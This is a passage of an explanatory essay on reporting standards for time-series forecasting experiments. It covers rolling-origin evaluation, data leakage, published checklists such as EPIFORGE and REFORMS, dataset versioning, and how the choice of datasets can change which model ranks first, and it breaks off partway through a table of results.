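# Reporting standards for time-series forecasting evaluation

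## What a forecasting experiment is and what its report is for

Time-series forecasting means estimating future values of a quantity from its past values, sometimes with other information such as the weather or the calendar. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, shops forecast sales, and central banks forecast inflation. For a long time, mainly statisticians and econometricians studied the subject, but many machine-learning researchers now work on it too. A typical machine-learning paper introduces a new model and reports that it forecasts better than earlier ones on some public data.

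In a forecasting experiment, researchers take a complete record, withhold its last stretch from the model, have the model forecast that stretch, and measure how far the forecasts fall from what happened. This involves a dozen or more choices, and readers can judge the result only if the authors state them. Tashman (2000), whose article became the standard treatment of such tests, observed that forecasters had paid attention to which series they used and how they measured error, but had not formally analysed how they ran the tests, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. A reporting guideline lists what authors must disclose about the experiment. It differs from a guide to good method, since authors can follow it fully and still have run a poor test, but their disclosures at least let readers see that.

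### The parts of the experiment

In an invented example, an electricity supplier records a town's average demand for every hour from Monday 1 January to Monday 19 February 2024. The 1,200 values over these 50 days form a *time series* with a *time step* of one hour. Each value is an average over a full hour, so the *aggregation interval* is also one hour.

Suppose it is midnight at the end of 9 February, and the supplier wants a forecast for each hour of the next day. The last value available is the one for 23:00 to midnight. This is the *forecast origin*, the last moment whose data a forecast may use. The forecast reaches 24 steps past it, and that distance is the *forecast horizon*. The model need not receive the whole history. Here it receives only the 48 values of 8 and 9 February, its *look-back window*. In symbols, with origin t, look-back length W and horizon H, the forecast for h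 steps ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(y_{t-W+1}, \dots, y_t;\ \theta), \qquad h = 1, \dots, H$$

where g is the model and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the example W is 48 and H is 24.

A forecast must not use data from after its origin, and software can check this. *EasyResearch* (2026), which describes a forecasting tool for researchers who do not program, includes an automated test that changes every value after the origin and confirms that the forecasts stay the same. If a forecast changed, information from the future would have reached the model, a fault that forecasters call leakage.

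Training needs data of its own, so the researchers cut the 1,200 hours into three stretches in order of date:

| Period | Dates in 2024 | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 January to 4 February | 840 | fitting the parameters |
| Validation | 5 to 9 February | 120 | choosing settings, such as the look-back length |
| Test | 10 to 19 February | 240 | scoring the finished model |

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) used the same proportions, 70, 10 and 20 per cent, on four public datasets in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. To make training examples, the researchers slide a 72-hour frame (48 hours of input and 24 of output) through the training period one hour at a time, which gives 840 − 72 + 1 = 769 examples. These provide much less evidence than 769 independent examples would, because neighbouring frames share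 71 of their 72 values. Only 11 frames fit into the period without overlapping.

A single forecast from midnight at the end of 9 February would show only how the model did on one Saturday. Most researchers therefore move the origin forward and forecast again, which is called *rolling-origin evaluation*. Each pair of look-back and horizon that they score is a *test window*. If the origin moves a day at a time, the test period holds 10 windows and 240 forecasts, one for each hour. If it moves an hour at a time, there are 217 windows and 5,208 forecasts, and the hours no longer count equally, because the first hour of 10 February enters the average once and most hours enter it 24 times.

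The number of origins and the horizon do not fully specify a rolling-origin evaluation. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) gives an example with 25 observations, eight origins and forecasts up to three steps ahead. If the origins run from observation 15 to 22, every forecast can be compared with three actual values, which gives 24 errors. If they run from 17 to 24, the last two forecasts extend past the end of the data, leaving eight errors at one step ahead, seven at two steps and six at three. Both designs fit the description "eight rolling origins, horizon three", and Svetunkov warns that results from different origins are not directly comparable.

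The choice between a fixed and a rolling forecast origin can change a method's measured error. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) shows this with the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. On one monthly series, the forecast's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 37.10 from a fixed origin and 31.23 from a rolling one, where each forecast starts from a more recent value. The error fell by 16 per cent although the method was the same and has no parameters. Exponential smoothing, an established statistical method, scored 29.93 on the same series, which is 19 per cent better than the fixed-origin naive figure and 4 per cent better than the rolling-origin one.

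The forecast for 10 February has its targets in the test period but its look-back window in the validation period. This is legitimate, since the supplier would have had those values that night. A team that kept the whole 72-hour frame inside the test period would have 169 windows instead of 217 and would never score the first two days. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a new forecasting model, makes its method clear by giving inclusive dates for its periods and noting that the validation and test dates refer to the forecast values, not the inputs. For the town, a sufficient statement would be: "Test targets 10 to 19 February 2024; origin every hour; 217 windows; look-back 48 hours; horizon 24 hours; no retraining." *Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer data as the origin moves. Without it, the model still receives the new values as inputs, but its parameters stay the same.

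The last part is the score, a rule that turns all the errors (actual value minus forecast) into one number. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors. The mean squared error averages their squares, so it gives large errors more weight.

### Why the order of time matters

Researchers can skip most of this in many prediction tasks. To predict the price of a house from its size and age, for example, they can shuffle the houses, train a model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest, because one house gives little information about another.

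Electricity demand at three in the afternoon is close to demand at two and at four. If a researcher shuffles the hours and puts 80 per cent of them into training, about 96 per cent of the test hours will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The model then only has to fill small gaps between known values, whereas a real forecaster has no values from after the time the forecast is made.

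Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, measured the effect on about 3.88 million one-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. With a random split, two popular decision-tree methods, Random Forest and XGBoost, reached 0.99 and 0.98. With a chronological split of the same records, they fell to −0.36 and −0.10. The ranking also changed: ridge regression, a simple linear method, had lower squared error than both in every time-aware comparison. The study covers only one ship, and it is not forecasting in the strict sense used above, because the models estimated fuel use from operating conditions such as speed. The mechanism still applies to forecasting, because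 it requires only that records resemble their neighbours.

The other difficulty is drift. A series is *stationary* if the joint distribution of any stretch of it is the same wherever in time the stretch lies. Most series of practical interest are not stationary. Demand, for example, follows the seasons and jumps when a factory opens. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a rising series because the test values lie outside the range of the training values, and these models extrapolate poorly. They also point out that if a sudden break comes after the end of the test data, even a careful rolling-origin evaluation will grossly underestimate the later error, a limit that no test design removes.

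Shuffling is sometimes acceptable. Researchers routinely present training examples to the model in random order, which doesn't change which hours belong to which period. Hewamalage and colleagues also defend random cross-validation (repeated random splits, with each part of the data serving once as the test) when the model uses only a fixed number of past values, the series is stationary, and the remaining errors are not correlated in time. This can help when a series is too short to spare a separate test period. The town's raw demand series would not meet these conditions. Authors who shuffle should state what they shuffled and, if they used random cross-validation, show that the conditions hold.

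### Reproducing, comparing, generalising

People read a forecasting paper for different purposes, and the information that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

Some readers want to reproduce the reported numbers. Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, call a result reproducible if independent researchers get the same numerical results by applying the same methods to the same data. (If they reach the same qualitative conclusion on different data, the finding is replicable. Some writers swap the two terms.) They tried to reproduce a prize-winning 2003 paper by Miller and Williams about seasonal adjustment, which reported results on 55 monthly series. Two teams worked first from the published text, then from Miller and Williams's clarifications. Their final results were close, but 23 of 60 error figures still differed slightly because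 the teams' software had produced different smoothing parameters. When the teams used identical parameters, their results matched exactly.

Neither team could match the published figures. The original paper left out details including how the smoothing started and whether the forecasts were rolling. Miller and Williams had found one of the two proposed methods at least as good as the standard method, but in the new results it was worse at longer horizons.

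Reproducing a result requires very detailed reporting. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends that researchers provide the input data, the computational steps with their parameters, and the computing environment, including the software libraries. It also warns that a result can be exactly reproducible and still wrong, since an unnoticed bug will produce the same wrong number each time the code runs.

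Other readers want to compare two papers. They don't need the library versions, but the models in both experiments must have been given the same task. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) define a *task* in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tests, as a dataset together with the horizon, the evaluation cutoffs (their term for origins), the columns to forecast, the columns that serve as extra inputs, and the error measure. One dataset can yield many tasks, so two papers that share a dataset may still not be comparable.

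Knowing that two models were tested on the same task is not enough to explain a difference in their scores. On hourly electricity use by 321 customers, Moretti and colleagues ran one Transformer (a common neural-network design) with and without a few parameters specific to each customer. Its mean squared error was 0.136 with them and 0.151 without, a gap of ten per cent. A reader who found these two numbers in separate papers could easily attribute the gap to a better architecture. Moretti and colleagues say that papers often don't discuss this choice, and readers have to find it in the code.

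Other readers want to know whether the result will hold elsewhere, such as next year or for another town. Code helps them very little. They need to know what the data represent, what period the test covered, and which inputs a forecaster would have had at the origin. A test on ten days of February, however well documented, gives the town's supplier no evidence about July. The icebreaker study shows why the inputs matter. Its models did best with the ship's speed through the water, but only speed over ground is available before departure. With that substitution, the share of predictions within 15 per cent of the true value dropped from 89–90 per cent to 83. The National Academies ask authors to discuss such limits, and to say which features of a study they think others could vary without changing the result.

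A report can serve some of these purposes and fail completely at another. Anyone with the records, the code and the random seed could reproduce the 0.99 from the shuffled ship data, and a second team that shuffled the same way could fairly compare its own model with it. The 0.99 would still be no guide to how well the model would forecast the next voyage.

### An error of 0.35

Abstracts often make claims like this invented one: "Our model forecasts hourly electricity demand with an error of 0.35, ten per cent better than the best earlier model."

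An error of 0.35 can't be interpreted without knowing the metric, the scale and the dataset. Many papers rescale each series before scoring, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the town's demand has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, a mean absolute error of 0.35 on rescaled data is a typical miss of 7 megawatts. A mean squared error of 0.35 has a root of 0.59, which is nearly 12 megawatts. If the data were left in gigawatts, the error is 350 megawatts, which might be excellent for a large country. The same score can also be good on one dataset and bad on another. In the experiments of Moretti and colleagues, at a horizon of 96 hours, eight model variants scored between 0.136 and 0.180 on the electricity data and between 0.392 and 0.540 on hourly road traffic, so 0.35 would be much worse than all eight on electricity and better than all eight on traffic.

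"Ten per cent better" puts the earlier model at about 0.39. If these are squared errors, the improvement in the original units is only about five per cent. And a reader would still have to ask:

- Whose demand is it, over which years, and from which version of the data file?
- Did the meters record hourly values, or did someone average shorter readings? What did the authors do about missing hours?
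- How long was the look-back window? Did the model also receive temperatures, and were these measured values or the weather forecasts available at the time?
- Does the model have separate parameters for each customer or region?
- When did the training data end, and did the authors retrain during the test?
- Is the forecast for the next hour, the next day or the next week, and from how many origins?
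- Who decided which earlier model was best? Did the authors run it themselves, with as much tuning as their own, or copy its score from another paper?
- Would the ten per cent survive a second training run with a different random seed?
- Can another team obtain the code, and on what hardware and software did it run?

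## Existing checklists and what they ask for

Several groups of researchers have turned questions like these into checklists for authors to use before publishing. Four are useful for forecasting. One accompanies a dataset of network traffic, one comes from epidemiology, one covers any science that uses machine learning, and one comes from critics of deep-learning forecasting papers. They overlap less than one might expect, mainly because each group wrote down what had gone wrong in its own field.

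### Who wrote the lists, and how

*CESNET-TIMESERIES 24* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2024) gives users of its dataset 14 recommendations, intended to make their results comparable. The dataset contains 40 weeks of traffic records, covering about 275,000 internet addresses, from CESNET, which runs a network connecting Czech universities, schools and hospitals to the internet. The data come in four parts (all addresses, a sample of them, institutions, and the separate networks within institutions), each at three aggregation intervals. "We tested on the CESNET data" could therefore refer to any of twelve versions, even before choosing a recorded quantity, such as the number of bytes sent.

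*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) describes the development of EPIFORGE 2020, a guideline for papers that forecast epidemics. After some of its members reviewed the literature and found no existing guideline, a six-person steering committee drafted 20 items. It then ran a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts scores proposals over several rounds. Of the 69 people invited, 46 took part. Between September and December 2019, the panel scored the items in three rounds, from 1 (not important) to 10 (very important), and suggested new ones. Items with a mean of 8 or more were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and unresolved items went to a meeting in January 2020. The final list has 19 items, including several added through this process about the use of forecasts in public health, which a group of modellers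 working alone might have left out.

REFORMS grew out of a series of wrong results. Its makers describe one in the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. A paper claimed that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97 per cent accuracy, and news outlets repeated the figure, but the test data were the same as the training data or close to them. According to the post, this kind of leakage has affected hundreds of papers in dozens of fields. Nineteen researchers from computer science, the social sciences, mathematics and biomedicine agreed on 32 items, which are arranged in eight modules in *REFORMS checklist template* by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues. For each item, authors say where the paper covers it or explain why they left it out.

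The forecasting model card is the newest and narrowest of the four. Moretti and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, together with their experiments on design choices that tend to appear only in a paper's code. The card is a form with eleven fields, meant to supplement the general model card, a template that other researchers proposed in 2019 for documenting machine-learning models.

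### What each list contains

In the table below, a number marks an item that names the row's topic, either in the checklist itself or in its authors' explanation. EPIFORGE item 3, "Fully document the methods", is left out because it would apply to every row. The model card has no item numbers, but its fields are grouped under a general heading ("setting") and four design dimensions: model configuration (D1), preprocessing and extra inputs (D2), processing along time (D3) and processing across series (D4).

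| What the authors disclose | CESNET | EPIFORGE | REFORMS | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data they used | 1 | 5, 6 | 2a, 3a | – |
| Aggregation interval | 2 | – | – | – |
| Treatment of missing values | 5 | 7 | 3f, 4c | setting |
| Scaling and other transformations | 5 | 7 | 4c | D2 |
| Input variables | 4 | 5 | 5a | D2 |
| Look-back window | – | – | – | setting |
| Series modelled singly or jointly | 3 | – | – | D4 |
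| Global, local or hybrid parameters | – | – | – | D1 |
| Training period | 6, 7 | – | 5c | – |
| Validation data | 8 | 10 | 5c, 5d | – |
| Test period | – | 10 | 5c | – |
| Retraining during the test | 9 | – | – | – |
| Forecast horizon | 10 | 13 | – | – |
| How the forecast origin moves | 10 | – | – | – |
| Forecast made before or after the event | – | 4 | – | – |
| Error measure | 11 | 11 | 7a | – |
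| Combining scores across series | 12 | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty of the forecasts | – | 14 | – | – |
| Uncertainty of the score | – | – | 7b | – |
| Choice of baseline | – | 12 | 5f | – |
| Hyperparameter tuning | – | – | 5e | – |
| Checks for leakage | – | 10 (blinding only) | 6a–6c | – |
| Code | 14 | 9 | 2b, 2d, 2e | – |
| Computing cost or hardware | 13 | – | 2c | D3, D4 |
| Where the result may not hold | – | 17, 19 | 8a, 8b | – |

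Only three rows have an entry in every column, and all three concern the input data. An author would have to use all four checklists to cover every row. None of the four includes an item for the random seed.

Some of the gaps are surprising. The look-back window appears only on the model card, so a team could meet all 14 CESNET recommendations without telling readers whether its model received two days of past values or two weeks. The CESNET list also has no item on baselines, although its purpose is comparison. REFORMS has no item on the forecast horizon, which is understandable because the list must also serve other kinds of studies, such as those of patients or songs. The closest is item 3d, the definition of the outcome variable, but an author would report the horizon there only if they defined the outcome as "demand 24 hours from now" rather than "demand".

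EPIFORGE and REFORMS both have an item on uncertainty, but the items cover different kinds. Under EPIFORGE item 14, authors describe the uncertainty of the forecast. For a town's electricity supplier, that might be a range of 60 to 75 megawatts for noon tomorrow. Under REFORMS item 7b, they describe the uncertainty of the score, such as an average error of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A paper can report either without the other, so a single tick against "uncertainty" wouldn't show which one it reported.

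The model card can also misdescribe the model that was tested, as Moretti and colleagues' own example shows. Their card for PatchTST, a widely used Transformer forecaster, lists a look-back window of 336 steps, one global set of parameters and no covariates, which matches the published design. But in their main comparison, they gave every model calendar covariates, including PatchTST. In a separate test, these covariates lowered PatchTST's mean squared error on the electricity data from 0.134 to 0.128. Authors who use the card should fill in one per experiment.

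### Reporting rules and conduct rules

Any author can follow a reporting rule, such as "state the length of the training period", but some studies will break a conduct rule, such as "train on at least two years of data". Checklists that mix the two kinds of rule leave readers unsure whether a completed item means the authors did something well or only described it.

Pollett and colleagues state explicitly that they did not design EPIFORGE to advise scientists on how to forecast, and most of its items are consistent with that. Under item 4, for example, a team that made its forecasts after the epidemic had ended only has to say so. Item 12 fits less well because it calls for a comparison with a benchmark model where possible. Its explanation adds that authors should compare against published models that have clearly beaten simpler ones on the same target. That is good advice about how to run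 a study, and an author who ran no comparison can satisfy the item only by giving a reason.

Item 6 of the CESNET list is a rule about how to conduct the evaluation. It requires training to begin on 9 October 2023, the first day of the dataset. Koumar and colleagues say this lets the model learn from the whole range of available data and makes results comparable. A start date alone does little to achieve either aim. One team could comply by training for four weeks and testing on the remaining 36, while another could comply by training for 30 weeks and testing on ten. The difference matters in these data because one of the monitoring probes broke down for a fortnight from 21 May 2024 and recorded traffic fell. The fault would affect two of the first team's 36 test weeks and two of the second team's ten.

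Item 6 is also unclear for teams that retrain. If a team refits its model each week on the latest month of data, only the first fit can begin on 9 October. Koumar and colleagues do not say whether the later fits break the rule.

Conduct rules are useful in a benchmark. If two teams use different test periods, readers can't compare their scores, even if both teams disclose everything. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the conditions in advance, but only if they fix all of them, as Shchur and colleagues do in their definition of a task.

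Some REFORMS items are hard to classify. Item 6a requires authors to justify the claim that their preprocessing and modelling used only information from the training data. It looks like a reporting rule, but authors whose study has data leakage cannot honestly write this justification, and may discover the leak while trying. This makes 6a more useful than an item that only requires authors to describe their preprocessing.

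### The CESNET list applied to its authors' own example

Koumar and colleagues included a small forecasting demonstration in the same paper, meant only to show that the data are usable. It would be unfair to read it as a benchmark, but it is a fair test of the 14-item list because they knew the items as well as anyone.

One study fitted a SARIMA model to a single series, the hourly number of connections recorded for one internet address. SARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its recent values, its recent errors and its values one season earlier, here one week (168 hours). The study first forecast seven days ahead, refitting the model every seven days, and then forecast two days ahead, refitting it every two days. It scored both runs with the root mean squared error (RMSE), R² and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each miss by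 the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| | 7-day forecasts | 2-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10,951.26 | 10,293.81 |
| SMAPE | 40.66 | 40.86 |
| R² | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Item 7 calls for the length of the training window. Koumar and colleagues write that they trained on "monthly data (31 datapoints)". At one value per hour, 31 data points cover only 31 hours. The model also subtracts from each value the one 168 hours before it, which is impossible with 31 values. They almost certainly meant 31 days, or 744 values. But they also state that the model predicted 36 weeks, which leaves 28 days of the 40 weeks for training.

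Authors name their error measures under item 11, and Koumar and colleagues do so. They say lower values are better for all of these measures, which is wrong for R². Soon after, they treat a higher R² as better, so the slip did not affect their reading of the results. They also say that the model's order, (1, 1, 1), gives its three components equal weight. The three numbers are actually the counts of past values, differencing steps and past errors in the model, and the fitting procedure sets the weights.

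The most serious problem is that Koumar and colleagues changed two things at once. They link a 6 per cent fall in RMSE between the two runs to retraining every two days, but they also shortened the forecast horizon from seven days to two. On average, a seven-day forecast reaches 84.5 hours past its origin and a two-day forecast 24.5 hours, so one would expect smaller errors even if retraining did nothing. Separating the two effects would have required a third run, with two-day forecasts but retraining only about once a week.

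The description also omits how the authors treated gaps (item 5), although 99 per cent of the hourly address series have them, and the computing cost (item 13), although the second run needed about three and a half times as many fits. It gives the retraining frequency (item 9) but does not make clear whether each new fit used the latest month or all the data so far. The code is published, as item 14 recommends, so readers can look there for the missing details.

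Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2025) did not correct these faults in the journal version of *CESNET-TimeSeries24*, published the following February. The 31 data points, the remark about R², the equal weights and all six scores are unchanged. They clarified an ambiguous phrase about the SMAPE result but removed two useful details, the 36-week test length and the formulas for the error measures. The missing formulas matter for SMAPE because researchers use more than one version. The preprint's formula has a maximum of 200, while a common variant has a maximum of 100 and would give 20.33 instead of 40.66.

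The authors, reviewers and editors all had a checklist with an item on the training window, but an impossible description of the window still got through. The wording may be part of the cause, since "specify the duration" can be answered with a phrase like "monthly data". If the item had required the first and last time stamps and the number of values, the contradiction would have been hard to miss. Assuming the authors refitted on the latest 31 days each time, a sufficient statement would be: "Fitted on the latest 744 hourly values, first from 9 October to 8 November 2023; refitted every 168 hours; forecasts 1 to 168 hours ahead from each refit; test targets 9 November 2023 to 14 July 2024."

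### Whether authors comply

The best evidence on forecasting-related papers comes from epidemiology. In *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, Lim, Jafari and colleagues (2023) examined 176 papers from 2002 to 2022 that map the risk of dengue, Zika, chikungunya and yellow fever, which *Aedes* mosquitoes spread. They scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria adapted from EPIFORGE.

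| Score out of 18 | Lim and colleagues' label | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | low | 11 |
| 10–12 | medium | 48 |
| 13–15 | high | 74 |
| Above 15 | very high | 43 |

The median was 13, and two thirds of the papers rated high or very high. The weak papers were often unclear about their aims, setting or data source, and many papers gave too little information on whether their models would work elsewhere.

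These are fairly good marks, but only 86 of the 176 studies in the same review (49 per cent) checked their predictions on data held out from fitting, and only three of those used a fully independent test set. The scoring helps to explain the contrast. The nine criteria are weighted equally, so a paper can score zero on one of them and still reach 16 points, which counts as very high.

The review can't show whether EPIFORGE had any effect. The guideline appeared in October 2021 and Lim and colleagues ran their search in June 2022, so nearly all the papers they reviewed were older than the guideline. Most of the papers also predict risk in new places, not at later times. Three of the reviewers, Johansson, Kraemer and Brady, had helped write EPIFORGE, so they were well qualified to apply it but not independent of it.

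REFORMS instead started by collecting errors. Its count of leakage cases measures what researchers did wrong, regardless of what they reported. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many sound papers the affected fields published in the same years.

Many medical journals require authors to complete a checklist such as CONSORT, for clinical trials, or PRISMA, for systematic reviews. Pollett and colleagues write that this has led to demonstrable improvements in reporting. One of the studies they cite compared reports of randomised trials from 2000 and 2006. Such a comparison can show that reporting improved, but not that checklists were the cause, because other things changed in those years too. The claim also concerns checklists that journals enforce, so it may not extend to a list in the notes to a dataset, which no editor enforces.

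### The box-ticking objection

Authors may treat a checklist as a form to fill in on the day they submit, after they have made every decision about the study. Filling it in then does not improve the study, and may do harm if a completed list makes weak work look careful. The CESNET demonstration and the *Aedes* review both lend some support to this concern. REFORMS partly acknowledges it, stating that a checklist is "far from enough" to fix the faults of research that uses machine learning.

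They can also answer that a checklist should make errors easier to see as well as rarer. The CESNET demonstration supports this fairly well. Readers can tell that 31 data points are too few because the authors gave the number and the length of the season, and that the 6 per cent has two possible causes because they stated both the horizon and the refitting interval. A paper that left out these details would have looked better. But this benefit depends on someone checking, and the journal version shows that peer review does not guarantee it.

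Another reply is to replace the tick with something harder to fake. Users of REFORMS and EPIFORGE state where in the paper each item appears, and under REFORMS they must justify any omission. EPIFORGE items 6 and 9 let authors withhold data or code if they explain why. Requiring a location prevents authors from ticking an item that the paper never mentions, but it does not test the content, because an author can also give a page number for a description as brief as "monthly data (31 datapoints)".

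Kapoor and colleagues also advise against insisting on every item, and leave authors and referees to decide which ones matter for a study. This spares authors from filling in irrelevant items, such as the share of missing data in each outcome class for a forecast of electricity demand. But authors have the most reason to call an item irrelevant when reporting it would embarrass them, so the arrangement relies on referees to catch unjustified omissions. Pollett and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping to one field, arguing that guidelines must be specific to a subfield to be practical. Forecasting supports their argument, since REFORMS includes items that forecasters don't need and omits the forecast horizon, which is always necessary.

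The objection applies most strongly to items that any text would satisfy. The clearest example is "Fully document the methods", which an author can meet sincerely while leaving out whatever seemed too obvious to mention. Miller and Williams may well have thought they had fully documented their methods in the seasonal-adjustment paper whose figures Boylan and colleagues could not match. Items with a definite answer are much harder to satisfy without giving useful information. Anyone with the code can check whether a model is global, local or hybrid, whether its look-back is 336 steps, and whether it was refitted every 168 hours.

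## Datasets, versions and subsets

Researchers cut, filter, sample and average the datasets they download, and they often keep the original name for the result. Two teams can therefore both write "ETTh1" and test on different months.

### One name, different rows

Most deep-learning papers on long-range forecasting use the same nine or so public datasets. Four of these are the ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) datasets, which record the load and oil temperature of two electrical transformers over about two years. ETTh1 and ETTh2 each have 17,420 hourly rows. ETTm1 and ETTm2 cover the same two transformers with a row every 15 minutes.

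Papers rarely use all of these rows. According to the survey *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), the standard practice is to use only the first 20 months: 12 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The window counts in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) imply that a "month" here means 30 days. The paper lists 2,785 test windows for ETTh1, which need exactly 2,880 hours, or 120 days, if the origin moves an hour at a time and the horizon is 96 hours. The 20 months therefore come to 14,400 rows, and the last 3,020 rows, 17 per cent of the file, go unused.

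Other teams use the whole file. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared pretrained forecasting models with classical methods on 30 datasets, and split each one 60/20/20 from beginning to end. For ETTh1 this gives a very different experiment:

| | Usual practice | Jerome and Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Rows used | 14,400 | 17,420 |
| Training rows | 8,640 | 10,452 |
| Test period | 24 October 2017 to 20 February 2018 | 1 February to 26 June 2018 |

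The two test periods share only 464 hours, less than three weeks. One covers the winter and the other runs into summer, a large difference for data on temperature and electrical load. Either period could be described as "ETTh1, split 60/20/20".

Published descriptions of the datasets also contain mistakes. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the usual benchmarks, lists nine datasets with their sizes and sources. It gives the ETTm files a time step of five minutes, at which their 69,680 rows would cover eight months instead of two years. For the Weather dataset, which holds ordinary measurements such as air temperature, it cites a paper on space weather, meaning disturbances from the sun. A careful reader can catch the wrong time step only because the paper also gives the row count.

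Even a correct citation may not identify the exact data used. The Electricity dataset derives from a public file, ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014, which covers four years. The copy that forecasting papers use has 26,304 hourly rows, which is exactly three years. Anyone starting from the original file would have to guess which year to drop.

### Filters, samples and averages

Cutting rows shortens every series, but dropping whole series changes the population the experiment covers. For example, Koumar and colleagues began with about 400,000 internet addresses in CESNET's network data and removed those with fewer than 100 ten-minute values. An address needed only about 17 hours of activity in total over 40 weeks (100 of 40,320 intervals) to stay in the dataset, yet the filter removed roughly 125,000 addresses, or 31 per cent, and left 275,124.

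Excluding almost empty series was sensible, since hardly anyone would fit a model to one. But a network operator has to monitor quiet addresses too, and an average error over the 275,124 included addresses doesn't show how accurate forecasts are for the quiet ones.

Koumar and colleagues warn that if people filter the dataset again, their results may not be directly comparable with others. The effect could be large. At the end of November 2023, one university began using public addresses for its WiFi, which added about 50,000 active addresses to the network. A team that kept only addresses with a full history from 9 October would lose all of them, and so would test on fewer phones and laptops than a team that kept everything.

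Sampling raises a similar problem. The full set of addresses is so big that Koumar and colleagues encourage others to build and share smaller datasets from it, and they supply a ready-made sample. If two teams each drew their own random sample of 1,000 addresses, the samples would share about four addresses on average. The description "a random sample of 1,000 addresses" would be accurate for both, but readers couldn't tell from it which addresses either team used.

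The number of series depends on how one counts. FIT CTU, the faculty of information technology at the Czech Technical University, announced the same dataset as containing more than 800,000 time series. It probably counted each of the 275,124 addresses once at each of three aggregation intervals, which makes 825,372.

Jerome and Simon reduced whole collections to one series each. One of these collections was M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. They took 100 evenly spaced series from its monthly part, dropped those shorter than the 25th percentile of length, and cut the rest to that length, keeping the most recent values. Then they rescaled each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and averaged them into one series of 78 values.

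Forecasting an average is a different task from forecasting the individual series. Averaging about 75 series shrinks their random movements nearly ninefold if those movements are independent, but it keeps any movement the series share. It may also blur the seasonal pattern, because Jerome and Simon aligned the series by their last values and most of the averaged data have no real dates, so one series' December could fall on another's June.

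The resulting series is also short, at 78 values. Holding out a fifth for testing leaves about 16 months, less than the intended horizon of 18, so the score comes from a single window. On that window, the best pretrained model had a scaled error of 0.357 and ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had 0.351. Jerome and Simon mark this result as fragile. They also describe every step of the recipe, list the resulting lengths and publish their code, so the reporting is very good. But later authors might copy 0.351 into a table column headed "M4-Monthly", next to scores averaged over thousands of separate series.

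### Choosing which datasets to report

Even if every team used identical files, authors would still choose which datasets to report, and most papers report only a few. Roque and colleagues measured how much this choice can affect model rankings. They scored 13 forecasting models on 13 datasets, then ranked the models separately on each possible group of datasets of a given size.

A small invented example shows the procedure. Three models have these errors on four datasets:

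| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.428 |
| Model B | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.443 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.435 |

Model A is the best overall, but it has the lowest average on only two of the six possible pairs of the four datasets (1 with 2, and 1 with 4). B wins on 1 with 3 and on 2 with 3, and C wins on the other two. An author who picked a pair at random would therefore name the wrong winner 67 per cent of the time, and the inventor of any of the three models could choose a pair that makes it look best. With three datasets instead of two, A wins on two of the four possible groups, and B and C win on one each. The risk of naming the wrong winner falls to 50 per cent, but every inventor can still choose a group that favours their model.

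Thirteen datasets form 715 groups of four. Roque and colleagues found that six of the 13 models (46 per cent) came first on at least one such group, and ten (77 per cent) could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent in relative terms, so a risk of 50 per cent would fall to about 30 per cent.

The 46 per cent measures the opportunity to pick a favourable group of datasets, not how many authors search for one. An author who chooses four datasets out of habit can also report the wrong winner, without any bad faith. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless authors name the datasets they tried and left out.

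### One dataset that decides the ranking

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied the same problem with newer models. They tested the five models then leading the table of TSLib, a popular software library: DLinear (a simple linear model) and the neural networks PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. The 14 datasets came from energy, economics, transport, health and the environment, and ranged from 7,588 data points to more than 72 million. For each dataset, they searched for good settings for every model, trained the chosen version three times with different random seeds, and averaged the errors over the usual four horizons. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

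The enlarged version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained in the search for settings alone. It also concludes that slight changes to the experiment can overturn the belief that each new model improves on the last. The detailed figures here are from the 2025 version.

Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had a large lead, but nearly all of it came from MotorImagery, a set of brain activity recordings, where its mean squared error was 1.69 and no other model got below 3.6. Brigato and colleagues recalculated the average without that dataset. The last column of the table, calculated from their published scores, also leaves out the Exchange dataset (daily currency rates).

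| Mean squared error | All 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery | Without MotorImagery and Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
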